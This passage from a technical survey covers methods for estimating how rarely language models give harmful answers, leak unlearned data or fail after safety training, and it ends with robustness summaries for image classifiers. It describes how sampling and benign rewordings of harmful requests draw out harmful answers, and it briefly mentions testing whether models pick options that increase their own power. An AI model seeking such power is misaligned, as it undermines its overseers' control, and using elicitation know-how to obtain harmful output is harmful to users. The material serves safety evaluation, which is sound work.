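The results for trained language models all come from networks with at most four layers, and some methods did worse as layers were added. Between one layer and four, the average loss in the 2024 study rose from 1.37 to 1.92 for ITGIS and from 1.70 to 2.16 for QLD. ITGIS approximates a model as a sum of separate effects from each token, which Wu and Hilton think is harder to do for larger models. MHIS was less affected by added layers, but its random walk has many more combinations to explore when prompts are long.

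With the activation methods, a distribution that fits 512 activation coordinates in a small model may fit thousands of coordinates in a large one badly. Large language models often have a few coordinates with values far bigger than the rest. Parulekar and Liu say that their method's accuracy at modern scale is untested. Computation is also a concern, since GA-AMLS already needs 800 to 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations per target as QLD.

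The words in real prompts also depend on one another, unlike those in the test prompts, so a tester would need a second model to generate realistic prompts and supply the probabilities $D(x)$ that importance sampling requires. A developer worried about a single token could block it, but the failures that matter usually span many tokens, such as a long answer with harmful instructions, and their probability depends on every token generated.

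A large developer could afford to run a few direct checks on a large model. Repeating the $2^{32}$ runs with 30-token prompts would mean processing about 130 billion tokens for each distribution. That would be enough to check estimates down to about $10^{-8}$, where the measured probability would have a relative standard error of 15%. For much rarer events, testers would still have to rely on methods they had checked only on more common ones.

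## Measuring the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer

The rare-token methods above vary the prompt and treat the most probable token as the output. A chatbot usually samples its answers, so the same prompt can produce thousands of harmless answers and then a harmful one. The prompt's adversarial output mass $M(x)$ measures how likely this is. Here it is the probability that a judge labels a sampled answer harmful.

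A tester cannot estimate $M(x)$ from one greedy answer. Suppose harmful answers have a total probability of 1 in 10,000 and the greedy answer is a refusal. Greedy decoding then returns that refusal every time the tester repeats the prompt. If the tester instead samples 10,000 answers, the probability that at least one is harmful is $1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000}$, or about 63%. With 30,000 samples, it is about 95%.

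A harmful greedy answer is also weak evidence about $M(x)$. If the answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 29,000, and nearly all the other answers could be harmless.

### Greedy answers compared with 10,000 samples

Angell and colleagues took their 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard collection, and sampled answers at temperature 1. The table gives the results for all five models, which are small, open and trained for safety.

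| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If every request to Llama-3.1-8B had the same chance of getting a harmful answer, a chance of 1 in 7,400 would produce the 74.0%.

The number of samples per request can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples it had given harmful answers to more.

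### How much of this could be judge error

A test that counts a request when a judge flags just one of 10,000 answers is very sensitive to false alarms. The table shows how often the test would count a request that never gets a harmful answer, if the judge's errors were independent.

| False-positive rate per answer | At least one flag in 10,000 | At least five flags in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | Almost never |
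| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | Almost never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost always | 97% |

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, but they do not correct for them. Their results for Olmo-3-7B limit how large the problem can be. Even if every flag for that model were false, the false-positive rate would be about 2 in 100,000. If the same rate applied to Llama-3.1-8B, at least 68% of the requests to it must have received a truly harmful answer. For Phi-4, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 11%, so false positives could explain most of its 27.1%.

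This argument assumes that the judge makes false alarms equally often for every model. It might not, because some models refuse in a few words while others discuss the topic at length before declining. People could check this directly by reading the flagged answers to the roughly 230 requests behind the 74.0%.

Judge errors have changed results elsewhere. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) multiplies the success rates of attacks on language models by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. In one comparison, an attack that relied on many attempts had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), repeated sampling still found more harm than a single greedy answer after a similar correction.

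Several flags on one prompt are stronger evidence of a harmful answer than one flag. If half of a judge's flags are correct and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one flagged answer is harmful is 50% with one flag and 97% with five. But errors on answers to the same prompt are often related, because a judge that misreads one answer will probably misread others like it.

### Importance sampling over answers

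Importance sampling also works for whole answers. Angell and colleagues sample from a less safe version of the same model, called the proposal model, and reweight the results. Let $p(y \mid x)$ and $q(y \mid x)$ be the probabilities of answer $y$ under the original model and the proposal model, and let $h(x, y)$ be 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 if not. The estimate from $k$ sampled answers is

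$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(x, y_i), \qquad y_i \sim q(\cdot \mid x).$$

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers with probability 1 in 10,000 and the proposal model gives them with probability 1 in 10. If each harmful answer is exactly 1,000 times more likely under the proposal model, each one counts as 1/1,000. A sample of 1,000 answers from the proposal model would contain about 100 harmful ones, and the estimate would have a relative standard error of 9.5%. Sampling from the original model would take about 1.1 million answers to reach the same precision.

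The savings are much smaller in practice because the ratio $p/q$ varies between answers. The ratio is a product over tokens, so small differences accumulate. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently by 0.05, the ratio for a 500-token answer typically varies by a factor of about three. A few answers with large ratios can dominate the estimate. The proposal model therefore has to be unsafe enough to produce harmful answers often, but close enough to the original to keep the ratios moderate. Angell and colleagues blended the altered model with the original and used a tenth of the requests to find the blend whose estimates varied least.

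With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Across the tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling. They also applied it to ordinary questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer than invented facts.

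The comparison cannot check the smallest estimates. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples give an exact 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%, and most requests with a probability far below 1 in 10,000 produce no harmful answers in that many samples. Angell and colleagues excluded requests from the comparison if plain sampling produced no harmful answers. One of their estimates is 5 in a trillion, which is too small to confirm by plain sampling. Such an estimate may be far too low if the proposal model rarely produces the kind of harmful answer the original model gives.

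The method also needs access to the model's weights. The tests covered only single questions to models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. For models that reason first, the ratio would have to cover the reasoning as well as the answer, which would make the product much longer.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, without a proposal model. It regularly shifts more of the sampling to unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event, which it identifies using the model's internal activations. In weighted ensemble methods generally, each unfinished answer has a weight, and its copies share that weight. If an answer is split into four copies, each counts a quarter as much, so the extra sampling does not inflate the estimate.

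### Bounds that hold for any output distribution

An estimate of this probability can be too low by chance, so a tester may prefer an upper limit. Scholten and colleagues propose several that are valid for any shape of the model's output distribution. The limits require independent samples for a fixed prompt with fixed decoding settings, and they assume the judge makes no mistakes.

For a yes-or-no verdict, the limit comes from the one-sided exact binomial interval and is about 0.3% if none of 1,024 answers is harmful.

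Other judges give a score $s$ between 0 and 1, such as the share of a secret that an answer reveals. For these, Scholten and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of scores can be from the true one. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$,

$$\Pr[s > t] \;\le\; \frac{\#\{i : s_i > t\}}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

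This lets a tester choose the threshold $t$ after seeing the scores, but it works poorly for rare events. For 1,024 answers and $\alpha = 0.05$, the added margin is 3.8 percentage points, so the limit is never below 3.8%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million answers. A tester who fixes the threshold beforehand can use the binomial limit instead.

The same inequality gives limits on the average score and its standard deviation. For routine use during development, Scholten and colleagues suggest a simpler figure, the average score plus twice the standard deviation, which carries no guarantee.

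They applied the binomial limit to three models and the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, another standard collection. Greedy answers made the models look safer than sampled answers did. In one example for each model, 1,024 sampled answers to a single request were also more toxic on average than the greedy answer.

They found the same pattern in unlearning, the process of changing a trained model so that it no longer reproduces certain training data, such as private or copyrighted text. Other researchers had modified a Llama-2 model to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter. Its greedy answers suggested that no knowledge remained, but its sampled answers still contained correct facts. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on the probability of a correct answer was above 10%. The correct sampled answers are stronger evidence of remaining knowledge than these limits, because the actual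 probabilities could be lower.

### Leakage over repeated attempts

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what a person could learn by asking an unlearned model the same question $k$ times. If the answers get scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$, with higher scores for answers that reveal more,

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} s_j\Big].$$

With yes-or-no scores, this is the probability that at least one of $k$ answers reveals the information. To estimate it for one question, they sample $n$ answers, of which $c$ leak, and compute the chance that a random selection of $k$ from those $n$ contains a leak:

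$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For example, if 2 of 200 answers leak, leak@1 is 1% and the estimate of leak@128 is 87%. Putting the observed 1% into $1 - (1-M)^{128}$ would give 72%, but this method gives estimates that are too low on average because the formula curves downwards. The method that gives 87% is correct on average, but its estimate is noisy here because it rests on two leaks.

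The main test used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. The researchers trained a small Llama model on all the answers, then used each unlearning method to try to remove those about 20 of the authors. For comparison, they also trained a model without the data on those 20 authors. They automatically checked whether each generated answer implied the correct one.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 | Score on other authors |
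|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Trained without the data | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

NPO is a common method that trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely, and BLUR-NPO is a variant. RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning, finds those that leak, and adds them to the material the model has to forget.

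Even the model trained without the data scored 0.622 over 128 attempts. A model can guess a correct answer, and the automatic check can wrongly accept an incorrect one. In a test based on news articles, one question was which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. A model that had never seen the article gave the correct number, 669, in at least one of 64 attempts. Therefore, only the difference between 0.745 and 0.622 is evidence that NPO leaves knowledge behind.

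A model that scores far below the retrained model also differs from one that was never trained on the data. RULE's score of 0.041 suggests that its model avoids correct answers that an uninformed model would sometimes produce by chance. This protects the information from repeated questions, but the model may still store something that it uses to avoid those answers.

A low leakage score can also come from damage to the model. On WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous biological knowledge, NPO's free-form answers were gibberish and its leakage was zero. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option to the multiple-choice questions, the NPO model chose it more than 90% of the time. On the news articles, RULE leaked less than NPO over 128 attempts (0.68 compared with 0.94), but it also scored lower on material it was supposed to keep (0.20 compared with 0.30).

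Top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU barely rose with the number of attempts, even at temperature 1. At that setting, if the most likely token has a probability of at least 20%, it is the only one that can be sampled, so sampling is close to greedy decoding.

### Lower entropy as a remedy

Scholten and colleagues try to reduce leakage by making answers to the sensitive questions less varied. The entropy of a next-token distribution,

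$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Their method adds a penalty on entropy for the questions the model should forget, on top of an ordinary unlearning method. It can also switch to greedy decoding whenever the model's average confidence in an answer passes a threshold.

Lower entropy can improve a leakage score even if the model still contains the secret. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model gives two wrong answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and the secret a probability of 0.1. The secret is almost certain to appear in 128 attempts. At temperature 0.2, its probability falls to about 1 in 8,000, and the chance of seeing it in 128 attempts falls to 1.6%. The weights have not changed, so anyone who can raise the temperature can recover the secret. An entropy penalty during training does change the weights,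 but it rewards concentrating probability on any answer, which may not remove the secret. If the secret were already the most probable answer, lower entropy would make it appear more often.

Reisizadeh and colleagues object that good unlearning should keep answers varied while never producing the sensitive ones, and that the penalty acts on tokens regardless of the answer's meaning. Scholten and colleagues address variety by lowering entropy only on the questions to be forgotten and slightly raising it on others. When the setting for the other questions was strong enough, answers about real authors and world facts were more varied than with NPO alone, and the model's general performance changed little.

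That reply does not show that the model has lost the knowledge. In the TOFU results above, the entropy penalty did not reduce leakage. The score over 128 attempts was 0.764 with the penalty and 0.745 without it. Scholten and colleagues found less leakage with the penalty, but they used a different model and measured how many words an answer shared with the correct one.

The remedy makes more sense for a company that runs the model on its own servers and controls the decoding settings. Users then see only outputs from the distribution the company chooses, so they benefit from a lower probability of leakage. The remedy offers much less protection when people can download the weights.

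### How wording changes the probability

Each of these figures is for a single wording of a prompt. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without changing the meaning or trying to trick the target model. The table gives their estimates for two requests and for the worst of each request's 25 rewordings.

| Subject of the request | Model | Original wording | Worst rewording |
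|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning someone because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 0.15% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7 million | 0.14% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 1 in a million | 19% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 8 million | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so Angell and colleagues checked the result by plain sampling, drawing 100 new answers to each wording of 100 of the requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings produced a harmful answer. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The large differences are therefore real, but the exact size of a jump from a probability of a few parts in a trillion is uncertain.

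A tester who measures only the original wording of a prompt can badly misjudge how often users will get harmful answers. Searching for the worst wording does not solve this problem because, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* notes, finding an input that causes a failure does not establish how often the failure happens.

### Forecasting the worst prompt in a deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use probabilities measured on a few hundred prompts to predict what will happen over many thousands. They call $M(x)$ the elicitation probability of prompt $x$ and forecast three quantities for a deployment with $n$ prompts:

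- **Worst-query risk:** the highest $M(x_i)$ among the $n$ prompts.
- **Behavior frequency:** the share of prompts for which $M(x)$ exceeds a chosen threshold.
- **Aggregate risk:** the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each prompt once, $1 - \prod_i (1 - M(x_i))$.

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many prompts.

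The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log M)$. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts with scores above $\psi$ is close to a straight line when $\psi$ is large. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then

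$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b, \qquad \psi_n = -\log(-\log Q(n)).$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. Along this line, $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. For example, suppose that in a test on 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. Then $-\log_{10} Q(n)$ has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3, so the line continues as follows.

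| Number of prompts | Expected highest probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to chance variation in the test set. If the measured value at 1,000 prompts had been 0.03% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 6% instead of 1.7%.

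### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts per substance and used test results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a normal curve to all the scores, not just the highest.

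| Quantity | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 powers of ten | 2.4 powers of ten |
| Behavior frequency (1,000 test prompts) | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the normal curve did so 72% of the time. Underestimates matter more for safety because they make a model look safer than it is.

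These results mostly concern the probability of one fixed harmful text for each substance, or of a key word within it. A computer can calculate this probability in one pass, without sampling, but a model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing a key word. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 powers of ten. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would pass 50%. A smaller error is easier to achieve here because 500 samples cannot measure probabilities far below 1 in 500, so the values cover a much narrower range.

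The method also worked when the developer's instructions varied instead of the user's request. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 instructions with a model's help and measured how often the model picked undesirable answers to multiple-choice questions, such as options that increased its own power. The method's average error in estimating the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the normal curve. Answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does when it acts freely.

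In every test, the forecast and deployment prompts came from the same source. A real deployment can bring new kinds of prompts, and people seeking harmful answers will change their approach when one fails. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows mathematically that the forecast is usually too high, but that it can be too low if the test set misses a rare group of prompts with a high failure rate. Safety training does not necessarily fix this. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that lowering every risk score by the same factor leaves the shape of the tail unchanged, so a forecast that was too low may remain too low.

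Angell and colleagues also used their importance-sampling estimates for a simpler forecast. If a share $F(\tau)$ of test prompts have $M(x) \le \tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts has $M(x) > \tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. If one prompt in 1,000 has $M(x)$ above 1%, the chance is 63% for 1,000 new prompts and 99% for 5,000. They computed $F$ from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted the results for the remaining 70% well. Because the split was random, rewordings of the same request could fall on both sides, which makes the test easier than predicting results for new requests in deployment. Without an extreme-value fit, the method cannot predict the effect of prompts too rare to appear in the test set.

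### Measuring a whole distribution of prompts

Both forecasts require $M(x)$ for each test prompt, which is hard or impossible to measure for a model that a tester can only use over the internet. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method that uses only the prompts and the answers. It turns a list of 200 random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens, using the token representations of a small open model called the surrogate. Small changes to the numbers produce related prompts, so RareTrap can use multilevel splitting with a score for how extreme each answer is.

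Eshra and colleagues measured wasted computation instead of harm by estimating how often a model writes at least 20,000 tokens or repeats itself almost endlessly. Among ten open models tested with the same distribution of prompts, the probability of an overlong answer ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. With that distribution, the probability was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and about 1 in 3,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting. The Claude estimate took 3,700 answers.

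The estimates also depend heavily on the surrogate. For NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B, the probability of an overlong answer was 54.5% with the model as its own surrogate and 0.9% with a small Qwen model as the surrogate. Each surrogate defines a different distribution of prompts, so both figures can be correct. The prompts are random strings of tokens, not questions people ask, and Eshra and colleagues say their estimates do not predict how common the behavior is in normal use.

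Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates agreed with plain sampling in the four cases they compared, but they did not check much rarer events. Applying the method to harmful answers would also require a judge that gives finely graded scores. Eshra and colleagues warn that ties between scores can bias the estimate, and a judge with only five possible scores, such as StrongREJECT's, would produce many ties.

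### Rare failures after safety training

Developers also need to know whether additional safety training made a rare failure rarer. If a model doesn't fail in 2,000 attempts either before or after the training, they learn only that both failure rates are probably below about 0.15%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) measures the failure where it is common and extrapolates to where it is rare. The method compares the model's token probabilities before and after the training, then constructs a series of distributions that gradually reverse the change. Position −1 in the series is the trained model and position 0 is the original. At higher positions, the failure becomes more common.

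At a suitable position $\alpha$, they sample 1,024 answers and measure the failure rate $\hat P_\alpha$. The token probabilities of the failing answers also reveal how fast the logarithm of the rate is changing there. If that slope is $s$ and the line stays straight, the rate at another position $\beta$ is

$$\hat P_\beta = \hat P_\alpha\, e^{(\beta - \alpha)s}.$$

For example, a failure rate of 12% at position 4.5 with a slope of 1.6 gives a rate of about 9 in 100,000 for the original model and 2 in 100,000 for the trained one. A slope 10% steeper would make the second figure 2.4 times smaller, because an error in the slope has a larger effect farther from the measured position. Pernice and Aranguri had used a similar line in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (May 2026) to estimate rare harmful behavior in a small Qwen model. Reichherzer and colleagues get the slope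 from one batch of labeled answers and use unlabeled answers to choose the batch's position.

They tested the method on programming tasks where failure means writing insecure code, such as a password check whose running time can leak information. A program labels each result, which avoids the errors a language model could make in judging them. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000.

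The same answers can be used for an importance-sampling estimate, so the experiment is a useful test of that method. The table shows four of the 12 results on longer pieces of code. A ratio of 1 means the estimate matches the direct count exactly. The last column gives the share of directly counted failures whose exact code also appeared among the failures at the sampled position.

| Direct failure rate | Extrapolation ÷ direct rate | Importance sampling ÷ direct rate | Failures also found at the sampled position |
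|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 0.019% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

Importance sampling was accurate when the altered model failed in the same ways as the model of interest, but its estimate could be 75 times too low when the altered model failed in other ways. A tester can't detect this error from the samples alone, because the last column requires the direct count that the method is meant to replace. Comparing the two estimates reveals only some of these errors. They differ by a factor of about 100 in the top row, but both are too low in the second.

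Reichherzer and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter model on fixed prompts and short pieces of code. Importance sampling may miss more harmful answers in ordinary language, which can take thousands of forms, than insecure code, which often takes only a few. Angell and colleagues alter their model differently, which might reproduce more of the original model's failures, but no one has checked their estimates for the rarest answers by counting directly.

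## What average, threshold and worst-case figures say about robustness

Most of the methods above give a failure probability for a single image or prompt. To describe a whole network, a tester has to condense thousands of these probabilities into a few figures, and the choice of summary can change which of two networks appears more robust.

### Summaries of a test set

Let $S_i$ be the adversarial share around test image $i$. Mean probabilistic robustness is the average of $1 - S_i$. Testers usually average over only the $n$ images that the network classifies correctly before any change.

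A threshold figure is the share of images whose failure probability is within a tolerance $\rho$, such as 1%:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[S_i \le \rho].$$

A tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean adversarial share among the worst fraction $q$ of images. It equals

$$\min_t \left[\, t + \frac{1}{qn}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(S_i - t,\, 0) \right],$$

where the best $t$ is the cutoff between the worst images and the rest. With $q = 1$ this is the ordinary mean. As $q$ shrinks, it approaches the share for the single worst image.

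Worst-case accuracy depends only on whether the region contains any adversarial input, not on the size of $S_i$. The last summary is the distribution, across images, of the smallest perturbation that fools the network, which the tester can measure without choosing a limit $\epsilon$ beforehand.

### Two networks and five images

Suppose networks D and E both classify five images correctly. The adversarial shares are for random changes of up to 0.10.

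| Image | D: adversarial share | D: smallest fooling change | E: adversarial share | E: smallest fooling change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (each) | 0% | 0.12 | 2% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.06 |

| Summary | D | E | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probabilistic robustness | 98.4% | 98.0% | D |
| Images with a failure probability of at most 1% | 80% | 0% | D |
| Images with a failure probability of at most 5% | 80% | 100% | E |
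| Tail average for the worst fifth of images | 8% | 2% | E |
| Worst-case accuracy for changes up to 0.10 | 80% | 0% | D |
| Worst-case accuracy for changes up to 0.05 | 80% | 100% | E |
| Median smallest fooling change | 0.12 | 0.06 | D |

Network D is fragile on one image, while network E is slightly weak on every image. Raising the tolerance from 1% to 5% reverses their threshold ranking, and halving the limit on how much an image can be changed reverses their worst-case ranking. E has the better tail average as long as the tail covers no more than 80% of the images.

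### Tower robustness

A threshold figure needs a tolerance, and checking it by sampling also requires a confidence level. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, argue that these extra settings make results hard to compare. They propose using a single number instead, the probability that the network correctly labels a random point in the region around a random image. They call it tower robustness, after the tower law, by which the overall average equals the average of group averages weighted by group size. If 70% of images are bright and the network labels them correctly under 99% of perturbations, and the other 30% are dark and it labels them correctly under 80%, tower robustness is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 93.3%.

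Unlike the usual mean, tower robustness includes images that the network misclassifies from the start. It also combines easily with formal proofs. If a verifier proves that an image has no adversarial inputs nearby, that image counts as 100%.

To bound tower robustness, Mu and Lim first test each image separately. If $k$ of $n$ random perturbations cause an error, they compute the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors when the true share equals the tolerance $\kappa$:

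$$\text{p-value} = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} \kappa^i (1-\kappa)^{n-i}.$$

The image passes if the p-value is at most a chosen error rate $\alpha$. With $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, an image with no errors passes after about 300 draws, while an image with one error needs 473.

Mu and Lim prefer this exact test to the Agresti–Coull approximation. In their example of 2 errors in 30 draws, the exact p-value is 0.9967, so the image does not pass. The approximation gives a lower limit of 1.53% for the share of errors. Because this limit is above 1%, it is evidence that the share is too high, although Mu and Lim interpret it as wrongly passing the image. The exact test for a share above 1% gives a p-value of 0.036, so the two methods agree here.

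If a share $A$ of the test images pass, Mu and Lim's bounds on tower robustness $T$ are

$$(1-\kappa)\,\frac{A - \alpha}{1 + \alpha} \;<\; T \;<\; 1 - \kappa + \frac{\kappa A}{1 - \alpha}.$$

The lower bound treats passing images as correct with probability $1-\kappa$ and all others as always wrong, and it allows for errors in the tests. If 90% of images pass with $\kappa = \alpha = 0.01$, the lower bound is 87.2% and the upper bound is 99.9%. With $\kappa = \alpha = 0.1$, the lower bound could not exceed 73.6% even if every image passed.

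The lower bound is valid but looser than necessary, because its denominator has $1+\alpha$ where the algebra gives $1-\alpha$. The derivation solves the same equation as the correction for a judge's errors. Fixing the sign raises the lower bound in the example to 89.0%.

A more direct way to measure tower robustness is to draw one random perturbation for each of 10,000 test images and count the correct answers. If 9,000 are correct, the exact 95% confidence interval is 89.4% to 90.6%. This method doesn't require a tolerance for individual images, but testing each image separately is more useful for finding out which images are fragile.

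*Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification* (Mu and Lim, 2024) shows how much the ranking of networks depends on the measure. In Mu and Lim's tests on CIFAR-10, one measure was a lower bound on the share of images for which fewer than 1 in 10,000 nearby inputs are adversarial. The network trained to reduce its tail risk had the highest bound, over 90.6%, followed by the adversarially trained network at slightly above 80%.

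| Training | Top-1 accuracy | Attacks that failed | Images below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 1.25% | 84.20% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.90% |
| Adversarial (MART) | 81.54% | 48.90% | 80.21% |
| Tail risk | 93.82% | 0.71% | 90.63% |

A different network scores best in each column. If misclassified images count as failures in the last column, the adversarially trained networks score low there mainly because they are less accurate. Dividing each network's score in that column by its accuracy gives about 98% for both adversarially trained networks, 97% for tail-risk training and 89% for standard training.

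At such a small tolerance, an image needs about 30,000 draws without an error to pass at 95% confidence. Mu and Lim kept adding draws until the image either passed or failed the test. Repeated testing raises the probability of a wrong result above $\alpha$ unless the tester adjusts for it.

### Distributions of the smallest fooling change

Two networks can have the same worst-case accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.1 even though most images fail just beyond 0.1 in one network and only beyond 0.3 in the other. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues therefore measure a critical $\epsilon$ for each image, the largest limit within which the prediction provably stays correct.

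Bosman and colleagues find an image's critical value, the perturbation size up to which it is safe, by repeatedly narrowing a range. If a verifier proves that the image is safe up to 0.025 but finds an adversarial input within 0.05, the critical value lies between the two, and the next query can test 0.0375. They run several queries at once because some take much longer than others or never finish. If the verifier proves that the image is safe up to 0.03, they can cancel the queries for 0.01 and 0.02.

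The resulting distribution gives the worst-case accuracy at every limit $\epsilon$, which is the top-1 accuracy multiplied by the share of correctly classified images whose critical value is at least $\epsilon$.

Bosman and colleagues analyzed 12 handwritten-digit networks that were often used in other verification studies. For 11 of them, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. A tester could use this distribution to estimate how many untested images are fragile. For example, if the median were 0.02 and the natural logarithms had a standard deviation of 0.5, about 8% of images would have a critical value below 0.01. But the study checked the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is not very sensitive to differences in the tails, and the most fragile images are in the lower tail.

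The distributions did not differ significantly between training and test images. An image that was easy to perturb for one network was usually easy for others, although this correlation was weaker for test images. The wrong labels varied between networks.

Adversarial training generally increased the critical values, but most of the distributions were no longer log-normal, so a tester can't assume a log-normal distribution for every network. Verification was also too slow to give reliable distributions for some networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs.

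A critical value is a distance, so it does not measure how much of the region beyond that distance is adversarial. Two images with the same critical value can have very different shares of adversarial inputs.

### The PRBench comparison

In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods using 229 networks, seven image collections and ten network designs. The methods fall into four main groups besides standard training:

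- **Adversarial training** attacks each training image and trains the network on the result. The most common version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes ten steps that each increase the loss and keeps every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. TRADES also penalizes differences between the predictions for the original and attacked images. KL-PGD, a variant from *PRBench*, looks for the attack that changes the predicted probabilities most.
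- **Noise training** adds random noise to each training image.
- **Tail-risk training** makes 20 random copies of each image and trains on those with the highest loss, using the CVaR formula above with losses in place of adversarial shares.
- **Hybrid training** (AT-PR) finds five adversarial inputs with PGD and trains on the one farthest from the decision boundary. Correcting that input should remove a large adversarial region.

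The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise.

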